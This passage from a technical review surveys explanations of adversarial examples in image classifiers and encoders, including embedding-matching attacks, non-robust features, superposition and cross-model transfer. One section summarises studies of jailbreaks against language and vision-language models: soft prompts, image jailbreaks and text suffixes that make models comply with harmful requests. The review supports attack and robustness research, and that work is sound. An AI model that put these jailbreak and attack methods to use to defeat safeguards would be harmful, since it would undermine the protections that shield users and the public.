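The same study then measured vulnerability directly by training 192 networks on three collections of images, each reduced to four resolutions, and searching for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images, calculated from the mean squared errors the study reports.

| Images | Typical change per value, 64 × 64 | Typical change per value, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
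|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of dimensions rises. The change per pixel value did fall, and this measure is closer to what a person would notice. But the total length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. If the larger images had merely repeated each pixel, the length would have grown by a factor of 6.25 and the change per value would have stayed the same.

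Dimension may not be the only cause. One of the networks, a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, always received images resized to 224 by 224, so its input dimension never changed. Yet the mean squared error needed to fool it on vegetable seeds fell tenfold between the lowest and highest image resolutions. The finer detail in the larger images or the resizing step could be responsible.

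### Concentration without a boundary

To apply concentration to a match, we can treat all the inputs whose embeddings are close enough to the target's as the region to reach. The study extends the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to small regions. If a region takes up a share V of all possible images, reaching it adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the length of the perturbation, which is 1.5 for a thousandth of the space. Causing a chosen wrong label therefore shouldn't take a much longer perturbation than causing any error, and in the experiments it took one 1.5 to 2 times as long.

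Far fewer images match a given embedding than fall in a given class. Suppose a match requires each of 1,024 numbers to be within a tenth of its range, and that these numbers vary evenly and independently over noise images. The share V is then 10^(−1,024), and the additional length is about 27, or 18/255 per pixel value. The matches on ImageBind had lengths of only 1.4 to 1.9, so concentration alone is too weak to explain them.

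Concentration does imply some sensitivity, even without a target region. By the Poincaré inequality, if an output has a standard deviation of s over uniform noise images, its gradient has a root-mean-square length of at least πs. To first order, a change of length 0.32 in the image is then typically enough to move that output by one standard deviation. An encoder can avoid this only if its outputs barely vary between noise images. Average brightness, for example, varies a great deal between photographs but is nearly the same for all noise images.

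### Close to every image, but hard to hit by chance

Like the folded sheet of paper, adversarial examples can be close to every image and still be almost impossible to hit at random. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculate how rarely random noise finds one. Suppose a flat boundary passes at a distance ε from an image, and we add random perturbations drawn from a ball of radius δ. The probability of crossing the boundary is at most

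½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(m/2).

If noise added to a CIFAR-10 image can be up to five times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, the possible noisy images fill a ball around the original. Only about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of the ball's volume lies beyond the decision boundary, an exponentially small share, although the nearest point beyond the boundary is close to the image.

They also describe a model with this behaviour. Two classes fill overlapping balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart. In 10,000 dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies at most about 2 points in a million if the classes fill their balls evenly. Nearly all points lie close to that boundary, yet random perturbations almost never carry them across it.

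Sutton and colleagues then attacked trained networks and, for every image whose classification an attack could change, tried 2,000 random perturbations at each size. On the three smaller datasets, each network distinguished only two classes. The table gives results on test images, with the size of the random perturbations relative to the shortest attack found.

| Images | Attack succeeds (%) | Noise succeeds at 2 times the size (%) | At 5 times (%) | At 10 times (%) |
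|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 40.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.0 | 0.09 | 13.4 | 57.4 |
| German traffic signs | 77.0 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1 | not tested | not tested | 1.4 |

Noise counts as successful here if at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the label. The pattern fits the theory, but the success rates for larger noise are higher than it predicts. On CIFAR-10, if the boundary were flat, a random perturbation ten times the size of the attack's would have at most a one in ten million chance of changing the label, yet noise of that size succeeded for 40.6% of images. The attack may have missed the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If the boundary were half as far away as the attack suggested, about six of the 2,000 perturbations would succeed. For the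 few ImageNet images where noise succeeded, the boundary would have to be less than a tenth as far away as the attack suggested, or curve around the image.

A random input is even less likely to match a target embedding exactly, because the matching inputs form a surface with zero volume.

### Changing a few pixels by a lot

Shamir, Safran and colleagues object in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) that concentration explains only untargeted attacks. Only one other class probably lies just across the boundary nearest to an image, so the attacker can't choose the target class. They also point out that natural images could all lie deep inside their class's region, and then a theorem about most of the region wouldn't apply to them.

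In their own argument, they measure a change to an image by how many pixels it alters (the Hamming distance), regardless of how much each one changes. They take a ReLU network with k outputs and two images, x and y. They blend x gradually into y and record how the outputs change. Then they start again from x and reproduce the same sequence of outputs by adjusting only about k chosen input values. The network is linear near any point, so each small step requires solving k equations with k unknowns, which is usually possible. The altered x ends up with exactly the same outputs as y but differs from the original x in only about k values, because every step adjusts the same ones.

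On an MNIST network with ten classes, Shamir and colleagues found sets of 11 pixels that could be changed to make the network classify a digit as any other digit with high confidence. Their argument also applies to matching embeddings, because it involves reproducing the whole list of outputs and doesn't depend on a class boundary. For ImageBind, it suggests that changing about 1,024 of the 150,528 pixel values, or 0.7%, could produce any other image's embedding, provided the network is close enough to piecewise linear.

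However, the argument doesn't limit the size of the changes, and Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the new values may fall outside the range of real pixels. In the random projection, if two images differ by 0.3 per value, a match that uses only 1,024 values would typically have to change them by more than 100 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing the typical change to 0.3 would require altering about 13,000 values, which would cover the picture in visible specks. Small Hamming distance therefore explains why collisions exist between any two images, but it doesn't explain why imperceptible collisions exist.

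### The explanations compared

The explanations based on linearity, random networks and small Hamming distances concern numerical outputs, so they apply directly to embeddings. Boundary tilting and codimension apply if read as claims about which input directions an encoder is too sensitive to. The concentration theorems are much less relevant because they require a large target region or widely spread data. Neither condition holds when matching embeddings of photographs. The last three rows of the table cover the explanations from the preceding sections.

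| Explanation | Needs a class boundary? | Main cause | Predicts collisions as well as sensitivity? | Makes small adversarial changes inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | No | Architecture | Only if there are fewer outputs than inputs | No, since more nonlinear networks could resist |
| Boundary tilting | Yes, but encoders can favour the same weak directions | Training | No | No |
| Random networks | No | Architecture and starting weights | Sensitivity only | Only before training |
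| Codimension | No | Data, and training that ignores directions off the surface | Sensitivity only | No, since nearest-neighbour classifiers resist |
| Concentration of measure | Yes, or a large target region | Data | Only for large target regions | Yes for widely spread data, not for localised data |
| Adversarial sets of small volume | Yes | Data close to the boundary | Sensitivity only | Only if the classes are that close |
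| Small Hamming distance | No | Architecture (few outputs) | Yes | No, since the few changes may be huge |
| Jacobian | No | Architecture for the null space, probably training for the large singular values | Yes, near one image | No |
| Dimension mismatch | No | Architecture | Collisions for certain, sensitivity only in some encoders | No |
| Perceptual manifolds | Needs a threshold of confidence or similarity | Training | Yes | No |

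## Fragile features and features that share dimensions

The explanations so far cover how strongly a network responds to small changes, but not what a successful perturbation contains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that it contains real evidence for the wrong answer, in a form that people can't see. A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Researchers have tested both ideas mainly on classifiers.

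### Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to every input:

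E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can alter an image so that the feature indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it favours useful features whether or not they are robust.

Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. x₂ averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only x₂ is right 98% of the time. The best classifier takes the sign of x₁ + 40x₂ and is right 99% of the time. But the average input in either class is only 0.125 from this classifier's boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only x₁. Ignoring the fragile feature, x₂, makes the change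 needed to fool the classifier on an average input eight times as large, but raises the error rate from about 1% to 16%.

The geometry is the same as in boundary tilting, where a classifier gives a large weight to a direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, but in this example the fragile direction also improves accuracy on new data, so more training data wouldn't remove the tilt.

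### Training on images with the wrong labels

If perturbations contain real evidence for the wrong class, a network should be able to learn that class from them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered every training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled the image as that class. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the example of images of birds altered to be classified as bicycles, and of bicycles altered to be classified as birds. A network trained only on these images, with labels that look wrong to a person, learns to recognise ordinary birds and bicycles.

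The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Both correspond to a typical change of about two brightness steps out of 255. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images was:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Nine-class ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with a random target for each image | 63.3 | 87.9 |
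| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed targets provide the strongest evidence. If every training picture of a dog is labeled "frog", a network that learns only from what people can see will call the dogs in the test set frogs and get almost nothing right. The trained network reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

With random targets, the perturbations might also have shifted visible features slightly towards the target class. Goh measured this effect in 2019 and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The effect is unlikely to explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible content strongly indicates the wrong class.

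### Matched embeddings as training data

Another experiment in the same paper matched embeddings. For each target image in the CIFAR-10 training set, the researchers started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps to make its vector in the layer just before classification match the target's. They gave the new image the target's label. When they used an ordinary network's vectors, most of the new images still looked like the starting images, yet a new network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary test images correctly. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the images didn't merely encode the first network's weights.

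This suggests that embedding matching can copy information about the target that other networks can learn from. However, the vectors came from a network that had learned to separate ten labelled classes, so the search mainly had to copy information about those classes. An ImageBind embedding has to distinguish far more than ten kinds of image, and the experiment doesn't show whether matching one would copy equally useful information.

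Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a network trained to resist attacks, and this time the resulting images looked like the targets. A new network trained normally on these images was right on 85.4% of unaltered images and on 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25. An ordinary network was right on only 4.5% under the same attacks. They concluded that the vulnerability depends partly on the data, because changing the training images had reduced it.

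Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that the gain is limited. Their network trained on such images was right 42.2% of the time under an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 83.2% for a network trained directly against attacks. At 8/255 the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. When they matched images to their network's features, the results again looked like the starting images, so the network had apparently learned fragile features from a dataset designed to exclude them.

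### Perturbations without a usable signal

In 2019, Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. The search pushes the attacked network towards the target class while keeping the other networks' predictions on the original class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples. New networks reached 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples had reached 62.0% and 33.4%.

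Crawford and colleagues call perturbations of this kind "adversarial bugs". They are also easier to undo. After small random shifts, rotations and colour changes of the kind used in training, 86% of the images with these perturbations returned to their original class, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features, and claim only that predictive features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

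To estimate how common these bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. They measured how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. On CIFAR-10, 40% of the perturbations limited to 3/255 produced less than a tenth of that difference, compared with 0.2% of those limited to 8/255. Very small attacks thus often exploit a weakness peculiar to one network, while larger ones usually affect its copies too. But a perturbation that affects the copies may not contain real evidence, because networks trained on the same data could share a flaw.

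*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the fragile patterns are useful for other kinds of training. The study used networks trained with labels to build datasets of robust and non-robust features, then trained encoders on these datasets with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning gives two altered copies of an image similar embeddings, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion training removes added noise. Each encoder's score was the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to its output, divided by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images.

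On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.65 with labeled training but only 0.14 with diffusion training. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular kind of training and have little general use.

However, these patterns all came from networks trained with labels. A faint pattern that separates cats from trucks may not help much in filling in a hidden patch, so we have no reason to expect masked image modelling to learn it. An encoder trained without labels may rely on different fragile patterns, which researchers would have to extract from that encoder.

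### Three features in two dimensions

In research on superposition, a feature is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents some property of the input. Suppose a layer with two dimensions has to store three features: whiskers, wheels and wings. It can give them vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The layer adds up the vectors of all the active features, each multiplied by its strength. The next layer reads a feature's strength by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's vector. The dot product of any two of these vectors is cos 120° = −½, so activating one feature with strength 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −½.

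If only whiskers are present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU corrects the two false readings by setting them to zero. If whiskers and wheels are both present, their readings are both ½ instead of 1. If all three features are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero, as if the image were empty. The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

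### How small interferences add up

An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary images rarely contain. To increase the whiskers reading in the example, the attacker can strengthen whiskers and weaken the other two features. If the total change has a fixed length, the best proportions are 1 to −½ to −½, which raise the reading 1.22 times as much as changing whiskers alone.

The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose 1,000 features share 100 dimensions and point in random directions, so the dot product of any two is typically about 0.1 or −0.1. One feature's reading moves by about 0.8 if each of the other 999 features changes by only 0.01, with the signs chosen so that the effects add up. With random signs, it would typically move by only 0.03.

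For a change of fixed length, the best combination moves the reading 3.3 times as far as changing the feature directly. This factor is about √10, the square root of the number of features per dimension. Similarly, a random projection stretches the directions it doesn't map to zero by about the square root of the number of pixel values per output dimension. According to the superposition account, training may produce such an arrangement because sharing dimensions lets a network store more features, and the interference does little harm on ordinary data if the features are sparse.

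Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this interference might cause adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis developed the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which reports that Elhage's team had demonstrated such attacks in toy models. They also point out that the effect could build up over several layers, because false readings in one layer become part of the input to the next.

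### Toy models and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The training data varied in sparsity, from data in which every feature was always active to data in which each was active a tenth of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition. They then attacked each network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input and compared its vulnerability with that of a network without superposition.

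Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 in a replication of the original attack by Elhage and colleagues. The main exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The test inputs became sparser along with the training data, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis expect this to make them underestimate the effect.

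They also tested the reverse direction by training toy networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the robust one had half as much average interference. But many robust networks were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

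For ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis tested only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition in a real network. They compared versions trained against attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Superposition can't be measured directly in these networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition.

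They can think of no other explanation, but one is that a robust network may respond to less fine detail, so its activations may vary in fewer directions. That would make the activations easier to rebuild even if the features overlapped just as much.

Adversarial images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last block of the network, clean images activated 126 entries on average, images altered by a one-step attack activated 128, and images altered by a many-step attack activated 351. Gorton and Lewis suggest that many-step attacks are better at exploiting interference in the deeper layers. The higher counts fit their theory, but they don't report how many entries random noise of the same size would activate.

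### From correlated data to a successful attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace how correlations in the data lead to the perturbations that succeed. In their toy task, each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and computes a score for each class. The researchers can recalculate the right answer after any perturbation, so they can tell whether the network has made a mistake.

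Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_c be the vector that the network uses to read class c. For a fixed ℓ2 length, the perturbation that does most to raise class t's score relative to class s's is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

Evidence for a third class can also affect the result if that class's vector overlaps with w_t − w_s. In one of the paper's examples, three classes have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. If the evidence for them is 0.9, 1 and 0 respectively, the right answer is the second class. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for the third class raises the first class's score to 0.97 and lowers the second's to 0.93. The network now chooses the first class, although the second still has the most evidence.

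This can't happen with three vectors at 120 degrees. There, evidence for the third class lowers the other two scores equally, so the class with the most evidence always has the highest score. Whether overlapping features make a network vulnerable therefore depends on how they are arranged and what the network has to compute from them.

In the experiments, more crowding made the toy networks easier to attack. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In a separate test with two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty.

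The perturbations that the attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the formula gives the best perturbation whether or not the features overlap.

Correlations in the data affected how the networks arranged their features. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements of networks trained from different random starting weights was 0.18 when the classes were active independently, 0.47 when they were active in pairs, and 0.92 when they formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together. In a comparable setting, attacks also transferred more often between networks with more similar arrangements, with success rates of 5%, 33% and 98%.

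Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed the scores of every class except the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between the class vectors. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

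Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern. With stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, 6 dimensions captured 95% of the variance instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show that the overlap between class vectors shapes the side effects of an attack, but they don't show that it makes the attack easier. On CIFAR-10, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The paper argues from these figures that reduced capacity doesn't cause the vulnerability. The figures also suggest that overlap in the final layer isn't the main cause, although superposition in earlier layers could be.

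Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Superposition may therefore be the main cause of vulnerability in networks with little capacity and matter less in others.

### Real signal or crosstalk

A single perturbation can contain both real evidence and crosstalk, the interference from unrelated features. In the example with three features, two thirds of the best perturbation's squared length is real evidence, because it strengthens whiskers directly, and the rest is crosstalk. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, real evidence makes up only 9%.

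The two explanations differ on what makes up most of a typical perturbation. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the perturbation mostly adds patterns also found in ordinary images of the target class, so even a network that arranges its features differently could learn from those patterns. If the perturbation is mainly crosstalk, it changes features unrelated to the target, and the image's embedding resembles the target's only in networks with a similar arrangement.

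The relabelling experiment seems to favour the explanation that the perturbations contain real evidence of the target class, but Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition would produce the same result, because the perturbations combine features that are useful in themselves. This would require the network trained on the relabelled images to arrange its features much as the original network did. The altered images would then produce internal vectors like those of ordinary images from the target class, so what the network learned from the altered images would carry over to ordinary ones. Training on the same kind of data might produce similar arrangements, as it did in the toy networks with strongly correlated classes.

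Goh raised a related problem with the definition of a non-robust feature. Adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one gives a feature that counts as both useful and non-robust, yet an attack could change only the useless part. Ilyas and colleagues replied that a network trained on such attacks wouldn't work on ordinary images, whereas theirs did. The reply is convincing unless the newly trained network has the same crosstalk as the network that was attacked.

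To separate the two in the toy task, researchers could attack a compressed network, relabel the altered inputs, and use them to train a network with one dimension per class. Features would not have to overlap in that network, so it could learn the right classes only from real evidence in the perturbations.

### A test for encoders trained without labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness in terms of a label, so an encoder trained without labels needs a different definition. A natural substitute is to call a feature useful if it helps with the encoder's training task. For example, if the task is to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, the faint noise pattern left by the camera's sensor could be very useful and easy to disrupt.

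One test would be to alter random photographs, within a fixed budget, so that their embeddings match those of random targets, then train a new encoder to predict each target's embedding from the altered photograph. If the new encoder also predicted the embeddings of ordinary photographs well, the perturbations would have to contain information about their targets that other networks can use. To rule out shared crosstalk, researchers would need to repeat the test with new encoders whose feature arrangements are different from the original encoder's. If only encoders with similar arrangements succeeded, that would point to crosstalk.

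Sparse autoencoders could provide more direct evidence by showing whether an altered photograph activates the target's features or many weak, unrelated ones. Researchers would have to apply them to earlier layers, because two images with identical embeddings activate the same features at the embedding layer.

Stevinson and colleagues did a preliminary study of this kind on a CLIP image encoder, which had learned from captions instead of class labels. They used dictionaries of 49,152 entries to represent internal vectors of 768 numbers, and compared 10,000 images with attacked copies in which each pixel value had changed by at most 0.02. Rebuilding the activations from the dictionary raised accuracy on the attacked copies from zero to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested and to 11% at the last, so the rebuilt activations kept most of what made the attacks work.

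But these attacks aimed to change a label, not to match an embedding, and the study didn't vary the amount of superposition. Li and colleagues trained encoders without labels, but on patterns taken from networks trained with labels. So neither study establishes whether the perturbations that fool an encoder trained without labels consist mainly of real evidence or of crosstalk.

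## Whether a perturbation found on one encoder works on another

An attack transfers if it also works on a network that the attacker didn't use to build it. Transfer lets an attacker build a perturbation on a public encoder and use it against a private one. Testing for transfer also helps distinguish between explanations of why adversarial examples exist. An attack should transfer between encoders trained on similar data if it exploits patterns in that data, or an arrangement of features that any network trained on that data would learn, but not if it exploits internal directions that one network acquired by chance.

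### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that input perturbations can transfer between models because all models share the same input space, but that activation perturbations transfer only if the two models' internal vectors are aligned.

The same change to the internal numbers of two networks can affect their outputs differently, even if the networks give the same output for every input. The proof compares two such networks. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w holds the weights that read them. The second stores the rotated list Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with the weights Qᵀw, so the rotation Q cancels out. Any input perturbation therefore has the same effect on both outputs. But adding a vector δ to the internal numbers changes the first output by w·δ and the second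 by w·(Qδ).

Suppose one network stores (a, b), another stores (b, a), and both output the stored a. Adding (0.1, 0) to the stored numbers raises the first network's output by 0.1 but doesn't change the second's.

If Q is a random rotation, the best perturbation for the first network keeps a fraction of its effect on the second. The effect is equally likely to have the right or wrong sign, so this fraction averages zero. Its typical size is √(2/(πH)), which is 2.5% for H = 1,024. At that H, the chance of keeping at least a fifth of the effect, in either direction, is below 3 in a billion.

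Stevinson and colleagues prove a matching result for input perturbations in their compressed toy networks, where the best perturbation is proportional to Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). Rotating the compressed space turns W into QW and w_t − w_s into Q(w_t − w_s), and the two rotations cancel, so the best perturbation stays the same. The low transfer rates between some of their toy networks therefore came from differences in the angles between features, which a rotation preserves.

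In the vision transformers, the data seem to determine much of how the class vectors are arranged. Across networks trained from different random starting weights, the overlaps between class vectors had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.9 on CIFAR-100. These figures describe only the final layer, where the class labels have the most direct influence.

### Pixels, activations and soft prompts

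Gupta and colleagues then tested trained networks, starting with ten copies of ResNet18 that differed only in their random seed. Each reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make networks assign them all to another class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on copies they hadn't attacked. Perturbations added to the activations of a later layer fooled the attacked networks but rarely any others, even when optimised against seven networks at once. Perturbations at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the copies differ least there.

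The pixel result is weak evidence about imperceptible attacks because the ℓ∞ budgets were large, from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget is 64/255 and the largest allows any image. If the researchers first divided the values by their standard deviation, as is common, the smallest budget is still about 16/255. A perturbation that large can add visible parts of the target class to the image, which we would expect to fool any good classifier.

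One study tested this on language models using soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed in front of the text. It optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with the same vector size. It attacked eight models in three size groups, five times each. The prompts' success on the attacked model varied a lot from run to run, and even the successful ones almost never worked on the other models.

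Soft prompts did transfer between versions of one model. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved 13 versions along the way. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were made to attack. For the same text, the internal vectors of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

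Gupta and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether two models find the same inputs similar to one another, so rotating a model's vectors doesn't change the score. Some pairs of independent models scored as high as 0.99. This could mean that they differ mainly by a rotation, which would fit the proof. However, the printed formula leaves out the centring step. Without it, two models can score close to 1 just because each model's vectors cluster around their own average.

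### Images as activation perturbations

Jailbreaks are inputs that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer et al. (2025) contrast their failures with the successful transfer of text jailbreaks between language models and of adversarial images between classifiers. Gupta and colleagues report that even images optimised against eight models transferred little or not at all to others.

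Gupta and colleagues tested text attacks on 16 models from the same family. Each model consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can read. They optimised a text suffix against two models at a time and tried it on the other 14, without any images. Success rates on those 14 ranged from 0 to 100%. Rates tended to be higher on models with the same language model as the attacked pair, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

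The researchers interpret images as perturbations of the language model's activations. Every model receives text as the same words, but each projector converts images into vectors differently. On 100 ordinary images, no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but models built on the same language model had very similar vectors by the final layer. When the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the projected vectors directly against the language model, the attacks transferred.

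This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the proof. An attacker who alters pixels changes an input that all the models share, and the proof implies that two models computing the same function would be vulnerable to exactly the same images. The failure to transfer therefore shows that these models respond differently to the attack images, and different projectors are one possible reason. Each language model also converts words into its own vectors, yet text attacks often transfer between models.

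Sharing an input space doesn't guarantee transfer for text either. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compares 33 text jailbreaks on 20 models. Jailbreaks transferred more between models with similar internal vectors on harmless prompts. Training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts increased transfer further, which suggests that the similarity helps cause the transfer. Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those written in a cipher.

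### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

Image attacks with an easier goal do transfer between encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built a single pattern, with a budget of 12/255, that an attacker can add to any image. Like the task-agnostic attacks described earlier, it has no target embedding. They optimised it against a pool of CLIP-type encoders, and at each step they mainly chose the encoders that the pattern had fooled least. They then tested it on nine encoders outside the pool and on models that describe images.

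The table gives the share of their original score that the models lost. For example, a model that drops from 80% to 20% accuracy has lost 75% of its score.

| Encoders in the pool | Zero-shot accuracy lost, average of eight datasets (%) | Zero-shot accuracy lost, ImageNet (%) | Caption score lost, BLIP2 (%) | Caption score lost, LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 18.9 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
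| 32 | 73.6 | 62.8 | 52.9 | 24.2 |
| 64 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 29.6 |

A pattern built on one encoder had a substantial effect on others, and a larger pool made it more general. Patterns built on convolutional encoders worked poorly on vision transformers, but patterns built on vision transformers worked better on convolutional encoders.

The patterns' appearance suggests that the training data is a cause. Many look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering, although the encoders associate them with unrelated concepts such as cheese. Patterns found on encoders trained on satellite images resemble satellite images.

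These results count against the general claim that image attacks don't transfer to vision-language models. They are consistent with the failed jailbreaks, because an attack can spoil a caption just by removing information, while a jailbreak has to produce a specific change in behaviour. Gupta and colleagues similarly point out that many earlier successful attacks had easier aims than a universal jailbreak.

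Embedding matching falls between the two kinds of attack that Gupta and colleagues compare, because it changes pixels but aims at an internal vector. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* notes that pixel changes that target a classifier's intermediate features are often among the most transferable attacks. Images made by embedding matching may therefore still work on a second encoder, even though activation perturbations fail to transfer. Huang and colleagues' main results don't settle whether they will, because those attacks had no target to match.

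### How similar the embedding spaces are

Independently trained encoders use different coordinates, but the relations between their embeddings can be very similar. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate embeddings from one text encoder's space to another's without using any text embedded by both. They trained it on two unrelated collections of a million embeddings each. The training rewards translations that resemble genuine embeddings, preserve the similarities between texts, and return to the original embeddings when translated back.

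Across 20 translations between five text encoders, the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The correct embedding was the nearest of 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. On medical records, which differ from the training texts, this rate fell to 1% for one pair of encoders but stayed at 100% for another. The researchers were concerned that a thief could extract information from stolen embeddings, and they didn't test adversarial inputs.

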